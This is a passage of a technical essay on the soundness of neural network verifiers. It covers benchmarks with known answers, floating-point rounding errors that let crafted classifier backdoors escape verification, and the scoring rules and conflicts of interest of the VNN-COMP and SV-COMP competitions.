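Other constructions use convolutional layers that shrink any change to the input, or attention layers (the main component of transformers) whose output can't change enough to alter the class. In each case the tester can make the problem harder without changing the answer. SoundnessBench gives the tester much less control, because whoever trains the networks has to find out afterwards which counterexamples stayed hidden.

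Two of the nine methods give weaker guarantees than the paper's title implies. In 31 problems, the label depends on an optimisation program that computes the exact robustness radius, the smallest change to the input that can alter the network's answer. In 22 problems with polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched from 50 random starting points for an input where two classes tie, and kept the network if they found none. A failed search does not prove that no such input exists, and known answers are supposed to replace reliance on such searches.

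### False alarms and one false "verified"

Any counterexample reported for a robust network should be a false alarm. Marabou reported five, NeuralSAT reported two, and the verifier nnenum reported one. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT reported none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors mainly to numerical tolerance, the small margin of error a program allows when checking whether a condition holds.

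The small network from the first section shows how this can happen. Its output was y = 2x − 1, so y exceeds 0.5 only when x is above 0.75. Suppose x is at most 0.74999. Then y is at most 0.49998, and the claim that y never exceeds 0.5 is true. But a verifier that tolerates errors of 0.0001 can't distinguish 0.49998 from 0.5 and may report a violation. Troxell and colleagues deliberately created such close cases by setting ε to 99.9% of the exact robustness radius. The label is least certain in these cases, because the optimisation program that computed the radius also has tolerances.

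They also tested with ε slightly larger than the exact radius, where a counterexample must exist, but one popular verifier still reported "verified". To show that a network always recognises a cat, a verifier must rule out that any other class, such as "dog" or "fox", scores at least as high as "cat". A counterexample exists if even one class can. The faulty routine checked the classes in turn but returned only the result for the last one. If "dog" could score that high but "fox" could not, and the routine checked "fox" last, it reported that no counterexample existed.

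The corrected routine reports a counterexample as soon as it finds a condition that is possible, and reports "verified" only after ruling out all of them. If one stays unresolved, it returns "unknown". The developers quickly accepted the fix. Troxell and colleagues withheld the verifier's name to keep their paper anonymous during review.

The robust networks could not have exposed this bug, because when all the conditions are impossible, the last one is too, and the faulty routine gives the right answer. Robust networks can expose false alarms, excessive tolerance and proofs that take too long, but a program that always printed "verified" would get a perfect score on them. Tests with a planted counterexample would all be passed by a program that always printed "unknown". A test of soundness therefore needs problems of both kinds, preferably mixed so that the verifier's developers can't tell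 them apart.

### Logic puzzles and rewritten networks

SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino in the same competition, has both kinds. It turns 100 logical formulas into networks, and exactly half of the formulas have a solution. The inputs stand for variables that should be 0 (false) or 1 (true). A condition such as "a or b" can become the term ReLU(1 − a − b), which is 1 if both variables are 0, and 0 if at least one is 1. Subtracting all such terms from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only when every condition holds. To rule out fractional solutions such as a = b = 0.5, which also makes the term 0, a second output rises above zero whenever an input is neither 0 nor 1. A counterexample then exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

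These networks have only one hidden layer, so they can't reveal a bug in, say, average pooling. But balancing the two answers has also exposed errors in other tools. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), eight general-purpose program verifiers analysed code for neural networks with known answers, and 3% of their verdicts were wrong.

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, starts from existing networks and rewrites them so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. It targets stable neurons. A ReLU neuron is stable if the value going into it keeps the same sign throughout the permitted region, which lets a verifier treat it as a straight line. Suppose that value, z, always lies between 2 and 4. Then ReLU(z) is simply z, and the following expression gives the same result:

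3 + ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z)

If z = 2.5, for example, this is 3 + 0 − 0.5 = 2.5. Both new neurons switch on or off at z = 3, in the middle of the range, so the verifier has to approximate them or split the problem into cases. (The expression illustrates the principle and isn't necessarily the exact rewriting that ReluSplitter uses.)

The rewritten network computes the same function as the original, so the true answer is the same. Any known counterexample to the original also works on the rewritten network, so a verifier that reports "verified" there has a bug. Troxell and colleagues point out a limitation, which is that if the answer for the original is unknown, the answer for the rewritten network is too. Even then, if a verifier reports that the property holds for one version but finds a genuine counterexample for the other, its results contradict each other. Li and Nguyen designed ReluSplitter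 to make benchmarks difficult again after they had become too easy, and this consistency check is a useful by-product. The 2026 competition used ReluSplitter on 120 problems, some based on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

### Do artificial networks trigger the same bugs as real ones?

Zhou and colleagues compare their networks to the odd inputs used in fuzzing, which don't need to be realistic to reveal a mistake in the code. The best evidence for this view comes from Marabou. Its 2023 version produced false claims about the small artificial vision transformers, as it had at the competition for vision transformers trained on ordinary photographs. An external solver was suspected in both cases, and the bug may well have been the same, though nobody has confirmed this.

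The two bugs with known causes also depended little on artificial data. The auto_LiRPA bug depended on a layer's settings, so a network with the same settings trained on real images could have triggered it. The routine that returned only the last result could fail on any classifier with three or more classes if the user had switched on the relevant option and the conditions came in a certain order. Neither study measured how often these bugs occur in practice. But SoundnessBench found no false claims on any of its 16 fully connected and plain convolutional ReLU networks, which suggests the bugs it can detect are mostly in less common features.

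The false alarms came largely from problems deliberately placed close to the limit. A user who picks a round number for ε will seldom land within 0.1% of the exact radius, so treating these false alarms as typical would make verifiers look worse than they are. The tests could also make verifiers look better than they are, because the original SoundnessBench networks have at most 75 inputs, while a small colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288. Tests this small would miss a bug that appears only when a verifier handles large networks, for instance when it splits the work into batches to save memory.

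## Verified networks that fail in floating-point arithmetic

A verifier with no coding bugs can still certify a network that fails. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision. The computer that runs the network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and it rounds after almost every operation. A property proved for the real-number function may therefore not hold for the network as it runs.

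The usual format for neural networks, 32-bit floating point, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 doesn't exist and the computer rounds it to 100,000,000. The order of a sum therefore matters:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Each neuron adds up many products, and the file that describes a network usually doesn't specify the order of addition. Hardware and software libraries use an order that runs fast. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example, a sum of 10,000 equal terms that should come to exactly 1. The result was 0.99999994 on one Nvidia chip, the A100, and 0.99999905 on its successor, the H100.

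Rounding can also break even simple properties. SoftSign, an activation function that some networks use, computes x / (1 + |x|), and in exact arithmetic a larger x never gives a smaller result. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic, where x = 15 gives 0.9375 but x = 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The second result is slightly too small because the computer rounds the denominator up.

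### Two early attacks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses an optimisation program to check robustness. They took 64 images that MIPVerify had verified as robust, half of them handwritten digits and half small colour photographs. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just verify it as robust, then used MIPVerify to find the permitted variant closest to being misclassified. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to that variant to see whether rounding errors would cause the network to misclassify it. They tested each image with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, and MIPVerify's verdict was false in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is fast but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

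This attack used unusual images but normally trained weights. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, falsely certified none of the dimmed digits because its bounds were too loose to prove any of them robust. But when Jia and Rinard designed the weights as well, CROWN certified a network that behaved incorrectly under all five methods.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, went further by designing a network's weights to mislead the verifier. Their network contains a neuron that computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is about 10^17, so large that even 64-bit arithmetic loses the 1 if it is added before the two large terms cancel. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The optimisation programs that MIPVerify can use rearrange sums, and all three that Zombori and colleagues tried behaved as if the result were 0. MIPVerify therefore missed everything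 the network does when that neuron is on.

Zombori and colleagues used the neuron as a switch for a backdoor in a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel was brighter than 5% of the maximum, the classifier moved its answer up by one, so that a 3 became a 4. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images were vulnerable to small changes, the same percentage as without the backdoor, although the backdoor made all of them vulnerable.

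Anyone who inspects the weights would notice a value of 10^17, so Zombori and colleagues also built versions in which smaller weights, along paths of up to 50 layers, multiply to the same effect. With 50 layers, the average weight on those paths is only between 2 and 3, and MIPVerify still missed the behaviour almost every time.

The proposed defence is to randomly change every weight by up to one part in a billion. An ordinary network's accuracy stays the same, but the two huge weights no longer cancel. About half the time, this permanently disables the backdoor. In the other half, the backdoor still works but becomes detectable, and in one test MIPVerify found it for 98.3% of the images.

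### Theoretical and practical soundness

MIPVerify made errors in its own arithmetic, so it described even the exact network incorrectly. Verifiers that propagate bounds and round them carefully avoid these errors. But in *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 attack, showed that careful rounding inside the verifier is not enough.

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier computes with rounded numbers. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output of the deployed network, with whatever precision and order of operations the deployment uses, even if that order varies between runs. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval arithmetic and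 its variants, the methods verifiers currently use to obtain theoretical guarantees.

The sum from the start of this section shows why. Suppose a neuron adds 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000 in 32-bit arithmetic, so its output is 0. A verifier that uses 64-bit intervals can represent 100,000,001 exactly, so it computes the interval [1, 1]. This interval is correct for exact arithmetic but excludes the neuron's actual output.

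A verifier that uses 32-bit intervals and the same order of operations does better. It rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the first addition gives [100,000,000, 100,000,008] and the subtraction gives [0, 8], which contains both possible answers. But if the verifier subtracts first, it gets [1, 1] again. So sound rounding protects the user only if the verifier and the deployed network round in the same places.

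Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the problem either. Jia and Rinard pointed out that such a result holds only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep learning library that offers this.

Szász and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this gap. They built networks containing neurons whose output depends on the computing environment, such as whether it uses 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, or the order in which it adds numbers. The rest of the network can use such a neuron as a switch. In their example, a two-class classifier behaves as the theory predicts in two environments but swaps the classes in a third. The verifier misses the swap because it analyses the theoretical network, in which the switch never moves. They tested such networks on several well-known verifiers, and all were vulnerable.

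They also argue that practical soundness requires much more computation. One reason is that no verifier can check every possible order of addition separately. There are about 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and a neuron in a modern network may add thousands.

### Verifying the code that runs

One solution is to verify the program instead of the mathematical network. C code specifies the number format and the order of operations, and there are mature tools for checking C programs. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) provides 32 networks in C with 607 properties for testing those tools. In a first trial the tools performed poorly, partly because they did not fully support C's standard mathematical functions.

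The follow-up, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, has 912 problems, which range from single activation functions to whole networks. The eight verifiers each had 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, they answered 11% of the problems correctly and left most of the rest unanswered. Of their 1,018 definite answers, 225 (22%) were wrong. The overall error rate is only 3% because it also counts the unanswered problems. All but 10 of the errors were false alarms. The other 10 were false claims of safety by one tool, PeSCo, and made up about a sixth of its definite answers.

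The researchers supplied C code for the missing mathematical functions. One of the two libraries they tried removed nearly all of the errors that the tools CBMC and Pinaka had made on the affected problems. Two other tools, CPAChecker and PeSCo, then answered more of these problems but got most of them wrong.

Network size is the bigger obstacle. The hardest problems in the set come from the neural network verification competition and involve networks with at most 512 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 control problems in this group, and no other tool solved any. Specialised neural network verifiers, which ignore rounding, can handle some networks with more than a million neurons.

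ESBMC, which the same group develops, gave 295 wrong answers on these problems in its 2023 version and none in its 2024 version. The first benchmark had helped the developers find a mistake in an unrelated part of the tool. Correct answers rose from 162 in 2024 to 231 in 2025, but the 2025 version also gave ten wrong answers. In 2026 correct answers fell to 114, with no wrong ones. At present, code-level verification suits small components, such as an activation function on a microcontroller, much better than whole networks.

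In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot propose using constraint programming, another general-purpose technique, to close what they call a "significant gap" between theoretical soundness and practical implementation. Constraint programming narrows the possible values of variables step by step until it finds a solution or none remains.

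### Bounding the rounding error

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, avoids simulating the program and instead calculates how much rounding could matter. The method starts from a simple robustness check. The margin is the lead of the winning class over a rival, and the Lipschitz constant L limits how fast that margin can change as the input changes. If the input moves by at most ε, the margin shrinks by at most L × ε, so the network is robust in exact arithmetic if, for every rival,

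margin > L × ε

With a margin of 0.5 and L × ε = 0.36, for example, the check passes with 0.14 to spare.

A network in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and subtracts two allowances for rounding. E₁ covers the original input, where the user observes the margin, and E₂ covers every other input in the region:

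margin − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

The allowances hold for any order of addition. Apart from a tiny term for numbers very close to zero, the error in a sum of n products is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2^−24 in 32-bit arithmetic. For the three numbers 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000, the maximum error is about 36. The exact answer is 1, so the computed answer must lie between about −35 and 37, a range that includes both 0 and 1. The bound is crude, but it grows with the size of the numbers, so nobody can use large numbers that cancel to hide a switch.

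Murray also had to rule out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the format, because the error formula doesn't apply then. The certifier does this one layer at a time and uses the rounding bound from each layer to check the next.

For the networks it covers, the certifier takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor, and Murray ran it on all 500,000 test cases of a particle-physics data set. On most models it certified almost as many inputs as the check that ignores rounding. The exception was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but comparing the network's 32-bit run with a 64-bit run tightened the rounding allowances and recovered most of the lost certificates. Murray knows of only one other public verifier, ERAN, that accounts for floating-point execution on networks of this size. It was more than ten times slower and lost most of its certificates on most of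 the models.

The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks. In 16-bit arithmetic, the allowances become too large for certification to be feasible, yet many accelerators favour 16-bit or even 8-bit formats. Users still have to trust the program that issues the certificates, because Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program is a separate Python implementation without such a proof.

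### Fixing the arithmetic

Developers could instead insist that the network always run exactly as the verifier assumed. This is realistic for a microcontroller that runs one program. In a data centre, they would have to fix the chip, the library, the number format and the number of inputs that the chip processes together, and the guarantee would lapse whenever the operator bought new hardware. Even fixing all of these may not be enough, since Möller and colleagues found that an A100 can compute some networks differently when software splits the chip into virtual parts. A parallel sum may also group its terms differently from one run to the next, and Zombori and colleagues note that a verifier would then have to cover every possible grouping.

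Integer arithmetic is a more thorough solution. With 32-bit integers, both versions of the sum at the start of this section give 1, and order never matters as long as every result fits the format. For this reason, Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, whose weights and intermediate values are multiples of a fixed step. If the step is large enough compared with the possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest permitted value removes the error completely. However, the developer must train or convert the network for this, and Jia and Rinard observed that researchers had studied robust training much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

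### Does this matter for ordinary networks?

The worst of these networks were built to fail, but in normally trained networks rounding errors are tiny, and the evidence suggests that they rarely change a verdict. Murray tested a certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose code has a machine-checked proof. It issued false certificates for three ordinary 32-bit image classifiers, but Murray found them only for input changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. The standard limits for those classifiers are 0.141 to 0.3. At these limits, a search around every certified test image found no counterexample among ordinary 8-bit images.

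The C benchmark points the same way. When its developers translated 208 competition problems with known counterexamples into C, at least one counterexample still worked in 206 of them. This is weaker evidence, because it shows only that real violations usually survive rounding and leaves open how often rounding creates new ones. (Counterexamples that work on one machine and fail on another also cause trouble for the competition's judges.)

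Jia and Rinard argue that a small safety margin, such as verifying a network for ε = 0.1 but claiming robustness only for ε = 0.09999, is not enough, because the verifier's error could be larger than the margin. I expect such a margin would still nearly always work for a network the user trained in the normal way.

 

A network from an untrusted supplier is a different case. Murray took the digit classifier from the same experiment, added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard limit, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates.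 All three counts are minimums, because the search could have missed some. The certifier's proof of correctness was still valid, but it covers only networks that run in exact arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard describe a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept another party's network, and Zombori and colleagues worry about public authorities that use verifiers to certify AI systems. Testing the network before accepting it may not help, because a supplier can make a model answer differently on different chips, as Möller and colleagues show.

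A dishonest supplier has easier options than exploiting rounding errors. Robustness proofs cover only small changes to particular inputs, so a supplier can plant a backdoor that responds to a large, conspicuous pattern without having to fool the verifier. Exploiting rounding errors becomes worthwhile when a buyer checks the region where the supplier wants the network to misbehave. A buyer who relies on a certificate for that region needs one that accounts for rounding, but a developer who trained the network in-house can usually treat a real-number proof as a good approximation.

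## VNN-COMP: judging verifiers without an answer key

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026 its organisers had to mark thirteen tools' answers to 3,618 problems, and nobody knew the correct answers to most of those problems in advance.

### From submission to ranking

The competition takes about five months. Participants discuss the rules in spring, and until June anyone can propose a benchmark, which is a set of related problems. Each problem has a network, a property and a time limit. Networks come in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and properties in VNN-LIB, a format derived from the input language of SMT solvers. The competing teams then vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half the teams form the regular track, and the others form an extended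 track with its own ranking.

In July the teams submit scripts that install and run their tools, and the organisers run them all on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks one of three machines that cost the same. Two have a GPU, and the third has more CPUs instead. Teams may tune their tools to each benchmark but must fix the settings before the final problems become public, so benchmark proposers are supposed to supply a program that generates new problems from a random seed.

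A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. A crash, a timeout or the answer "unknown" earns no points, and there is no bonus for speed. On each benchmark, the best tool scores 100, the others score in proportion to their points, and any tool with negative points scores 0. The sum of these scores over all benchmarks decides the ranking.

Under these last two rules, the penalty for an error varies widely between benchmarks. In 2025 a verifier called CORA gave one wrong answer on a benchmark with 1,080 problems and lost 1.4 points of its overall score. It lost 92 points for one wrong answer on a benchmark with 12 problems, even though it solved the other 11.

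### Catching a wrong answer

When tools disagree, the organisers run the proposed counterexample through the network. If it breaks the property, every tool that reported "verified" should lose 150 points. If the counterexample is invalid or missing, the tool that reported the violation loses them instead.

A tool therefore loses points for a false "verified" only if another tool finds a counterexample. If all the tools make the same error, they each get 10 points. A tool that is wrong also gets the points if the others reach no verdict, as happened with Marabou's false proofs about vision transformers in 2023.

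*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists three benchmarks on which no tool found a counterexample. A program that always printed "verified" would have come first or tied for first on all three. On the vision transformer benchmark, it would have scored 2,000 points, while the actual winner scored 1,250.

Some benchmarks, such as SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, do have known answers. The organisers have not used those answers for marking, although both the 2025 and 2026 reports mention it as something to explore.

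### 2025: the dispute over a millionth

Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The other seven competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers presented the results in July. Later, while writing the report, they noticed that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently.

Wu (2025) told participants in a November message, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, that the organisers would publish two sets of results. In the first, a counterexample counts only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run it. In the second, it still counts if it falls short of a violation by up to 0.000001.

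| Tool | Score (exact) | Score (tolerance) | Wrong answers (exact) | Wrong answers (tolerance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

Wu pointed out that the choice only swapped fifth and sixth place. But it also raised the number of wrong answers from 62 to 495, which matters more for judging whether the tools are sound.

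The swap came from one benchmark of 200 problems about image classifiers. NNV reported "verified" for 190 of them, and α,β-CROWN got credit for counterexamples to 29. These add up to 219, so at least 19 problems received both answers. Under the exact check, both tools got full marks for those 19. With the tolerance, NNV lost 150 points for each and fell from first place on that benchmark to last.

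SoundnessBench gives reason to doubt that the exact check was right and that the 19 properties really held, because its proposers had planted a counterexample in all 50 problems. α,β-CROWN found all 50. NeuralSAT reported "verified" for 12 problems and CORA for 18, and under the exact check these 30 false claims earned full marks. Apparently a counterexample that narrowly failed the check still earned points for the tool that found it but no longer counted against the other tools. The exact check was therefore much more lenient towards false proofs, although it sounds stricter, and the official 2025 rankings are based on it.

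SobolBox made most of the additional errors, 382, on a benchmark of text classifiers. It samples a network at many points and searches for extreme outputs nearby, and its developer describes its "verified" answers as unsound. The 382 errors lowered its overall score by only 64 points, because a benchmark score can't fall below zero. NNV also has a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its 190 answers on the image classifiers. VNN-COMP scores such answers the same way as proofs.

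### What changed in 2026

Under the new check that Ladner and colleagues describe, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers compute the output with fixed versions of the software. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample counts in full. If the output falls short of breaking it by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets 10 points, but tools that reported "verified" keep their points.

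The small network from the first section had the output y = 2x − 1, so it is true that y never exceeds 0.5 when x is at most 0.75, and y is exactly 0.5 at the limit. If a tool submits x = 0.75 as a counterexample because its arithmetic gave 0.50000003, it gets 10 points under the new rule, the same as a tool that proved the claim. A tool that submitted x = 0.7501 would lose 150 points, because that input is outside the region.

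Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but now under an announced rule. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and accept that extremely close cases may still depend on the details of the computation. It is fair to tools that round differently, but it lets a false proof go unpenalized if rivals find only borderline counterexamples.

The 2026 competition was also the first to use version 2.0 of VNN-LIB. The old format could describe only one run of one network, while the new one can relate several networks or several runs of the same network, as needed to express a property such as "raising this input never lowers the output". All 24 regular benchmarks came in both versions, and four of the six extended ones came only in the new version. The organisers also published their evaluation platform so teams can test their tools under the same conditions before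 submitting.

These are the results for the regular track, which had 3,373 problems:

| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Wrong answers | Organisers on the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | – |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | Bak |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | – |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | Duong, Nguyen |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 | Johnson, Wooding |
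| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 | Koller, Ladner |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 | – |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 | Johnson, Wooding |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 | Kaulen |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 | – |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 | Bak |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 | – |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 | – |

The wrong answers include missing and invalid counterexamples, so their total is not a count of soundness bugs. Agate's developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out the tool's counterexamples. Agate lost points on 46 problems in the aircraft collision benchmark, where rival tools found counterexamples to 47. Agate was probably right about most of these violations and failed only to document them. To know how often a tool certified something false, a user would need those errors counted separately from counterexample errors.

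### SV-COMP: an answer key and a second opinion

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) does the same job for tools that check ordinary programs. It is older and much larger. In 2026, it used 36,402 problems with C programs and 1,731 with Java programs (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*).

In SV-COMP, every problem comes with an expected answer. A tool gets 2 points for correctly reporting that a program satisfies a property and loses 32 for reporting this when the program violates it. It gets 1 point for finding a real violation and loses 16 for a false alarm. The penalty for a false proof is therefore twice that for a false alarm, whereas VNN-COMP penalises both equally. The expected answers can be wrong, so teams may challenge them, and the organisers exclude any problem that changes after a deadline.

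In many categories, a tool must supply a witness along with its answer. A witness for a violation describes how the program reaches the error, and a witness for a proof gives key facts about the program, such as a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats. The tool gets its points only if at least one separate program, called a validator, confirms the witness. The verifier has 15 minutes of processor time to solve the original problem, and a validator has 5 minutes to check the witness for a proof. Validators also used to have 15 minutes, but the organisers lowered the limit to encourage witnesses that are easier to check.

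The system still has large gaps. The competition does not support correctness witnesses for memory safety, data races, or many programs that use arrays or floating-point numbers. For termination, validators examine them only on a trial basis. In these categories, a "true" verdict that matches the expected answer gets 2 points without further evidence.

SV-COMP also ranks the validators, and it faces the same problem as VNN-COMP because, for most witnesses, nobody knows whether they are correct. It therefore uses a vote. If at least two validators reach a verdict and at least 75% of them agree, the majority's verdict becomes the expected answer. Otherwise the witness doesn't count. If only two validators reach a verdict and both have the same bug, a wrong verdict could become the expected answer, although developers can contest the result. VNN-COMP's rule is better in this respect, since one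 valid counterexample overrules any number of tools.

### When does guessing pay?

Suppose a tool can't settle a problem but reports "verified" anyway, and let p be the probability that this is wrong. Under VNN-COMP's scoring, the guess gains points on average if

10 × (1 − p) − 150 × p > 0

which means that p must be below 10/160, or 6.25%. For SV-COMP the condition is

2 × (1 − p) − 32 × p > 0

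so p must be below 2/34, or about 5.9%. The limit for reported violations is the same, because 1 and 16 are in the same proportion as 2 and 32.

On paper, the two competitions tolerate almost the same error rate, about one in sixteen or seventeen, but SV-COMP is stricter in practice. Its expected answers, if correct, expose every false proof. Where it requires witnesses, a lucky guess earns nothing without a convincing witness.

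In VNN-COMP, an error counts only if a rival exposes it. If rivals expose a share d of the errors, the condition becomes

p × d < 1/16

If they expose half of a tool's wrong claims, the tool can be wrong 12.5% of the time and still gain from guessing. If they expose fewer than one in sixteen, guessing gains points however often the tool is wrong. NNV's image classifier results fall on either side of this limit, depending on the check. With the tolerance, 19 of its 190 claims (10%) counted as wrong, and its score was negative. Under the exact check, none counted as wrong, and NNV won the benchmark with the same answers.

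The calculation assumes that the tool has points to lose. If a VNN-COMP team's tool can't solve anything on a benchmark, the team risks nothing by guessing, because the benchmark score can't fall below zero. SV-COMP has no such floor, so a negative score in one category lowers the total. VNN-COMP could remove this incentive to guess by letting benchmark scores go negative, but one bad benchmark could then ruin an otherwise good tool's ranking.

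I don't mean to suggest that teams guess on purpose.

 

The same arithmetic applies when a team decides whether to fix a rare soundness bug or whether to enter a fast method that is usually right.

### Organisers who also compete

The VNN-COMP website lists eleven organisers for 2026, and seven of them belong to teams that competed that year. Those seven include both general chairs, Taylor Johnson and Stanley Bak, and three of the four evaluation chairs. The fourth, Christopher Brix, co-wrote a paper on one of the techniques in α,β-CROWN. Ben Wooding, who issued the call for participation, works on NNV and n2v. Organisers contributed to seven of the thirteen tools.

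Competitors also supply many of the problems. Teams that competed in 2026 had proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team had proposed seven of those. To make its image classifier benchmarks harder, that team had removed problems that an early version of its method could already solve. Sponsors can also have an interest in the results. In 2025, CEA-List, the French research institute that develops PyRAT, helped pay for the computation, as did MathWorks, which sells the MATLAB software that CORA and NNV need.

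Neither the website nor the rules in the 2025 and 2026 reports mention conflicts of interest. The main protection is that scripts do most of the judging and the organisers publish the scripts, the problems and the results, so a losing team can recalculate its score. This protection is weaker when the rules leave a decision open, as they did with the tolerance in 2025. The two tools that swapped places, NNV and nnenum, came from Johnson's and Bak's groups. The organisers handled this well by publishing both rankings and inviting comments, but a written rule would have been better than a decision made months after the competition.

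SV-COMP has the same overlap. Marek Jankola, for example, is on the organising committee and represents CPAchecker, which won one of the main categories in 2026. SV-COMP deals with this partly by giving every registered tool a representative on the jury that helps settle disputes. It also had a rule that tools with a Huawei employee on the team could not be ranked in a trial category for which Huawei, the technology company, paid the prize money. VNN-COMP could adopt a similar rule for marking decisions, so that nobody decides a question that affects their own tool.

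The overlap is hard to avoid because few people outside these teams know enough to run such a competition. I see no sign in the published results that organisers favoured their own tools. The α,β-CROWN team, the winner in both years, has nobody on the committee.

### What a high rank is evidence of

A high rank is good evidence that a tool can solve many problems of these kinds within the time limits when its developers choose the settings. Someone who downloads the tool may not get the same performance. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition entry separately and tells users to use the main version for anything else. Rank is also weak evidence of how a tool compares with others on the easier problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that Konstantin Kaulen entered as a baseline, solved 46% of the regular problems in 2026.

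A high rank is weaker evidence of soundness. A tool with many exposed errors will usually rank low, so the competition filters out some unreliable tools. But NeuralSAT came fourth in 2026 with 94 wrong answers, and a clean record depends on how well rivals search for counterexamples. The best tool is therefore the hardest to check. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples than any other entrant in both years, so its own claims were tested only by weaker searches. NeuralSAT and SuperSimple also aren't fully independent checks on it, since both rely on its auto_LiRPA library.

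Bak and Doug Wehbe built Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It finished without a single recorded error, which is better evidence than most new software can offer. But a clean record isn't enough reason to trust Vibecheck's proofs, or any other tool's, on an unfamiliar type of network. A user should look up the benchmark most similar to their own network and see how many counterexamples the entrants found there. If they found many and the tool contradicted none of them, its record is evidence of soundness, but if they found none, its score on that benchmark is almost no evidence. The organisers' long-term goal is to require a checkable proof with every "verified", which would make rivals' searches for counterexamples much less important.

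## Answers that come with a proof another program can check

VNN-COMP does not yet require a proof with each "verified" result, but the older SAT Competition does. It compares SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any values of a formula's true-or-false variables make it true. Its organisers have required proofs in the tracks for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013. *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024) says they did this because a solver's "unsat" answer was generally unreliable without a proof.

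### Four clauses and a two-step proof

A SAT solver works on a list of clauses, each of which offers alternatives joined by "or". It looks for values that make every clause true. For these four there are none:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

With two variables you can simply try all four combinations. With thousands of variables nobody can, so the solver derives new clauses from the old ones until it reaches a contradiction, and it writes each new clause to a file. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a proof for this formula with two steps:

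- Step 5 adds the clause "x". To check it, assume that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, and that makes clause 2 false. So x must be true.
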